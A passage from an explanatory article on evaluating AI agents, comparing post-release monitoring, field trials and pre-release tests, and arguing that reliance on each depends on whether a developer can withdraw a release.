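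But Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on AI systems in use, find that demand for monitoring is growing while there are few established practices, validated methods or even agreed terms. If monitoring shows no failures, there may have been none, or the monitors may have missed them. The first serious failure may also do its damage before anyone notices.

Field trials fall between the two. Testers can give an agent to a small group of people doing real work, or have it attack a company that has agreed to be a target, and watch closely. Burnham expects benchmarks to become more like this, with testers repeating a standard set of messy real-world cases every few months to catch the next jump in ability. Trials are slow and cover few cases, so they suit decisions about wider release better than comparisons between similar models.

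How much a developer should rely on each kind of evidence depends largely on whether it can reverse a release. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can release it to a few customers, watch for trouble and withdraw it, so it can accept an imperfect test if its monitoring is good. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do none of this. It has to rely on tests run before release, and it has the most to lose from using an outdated one.
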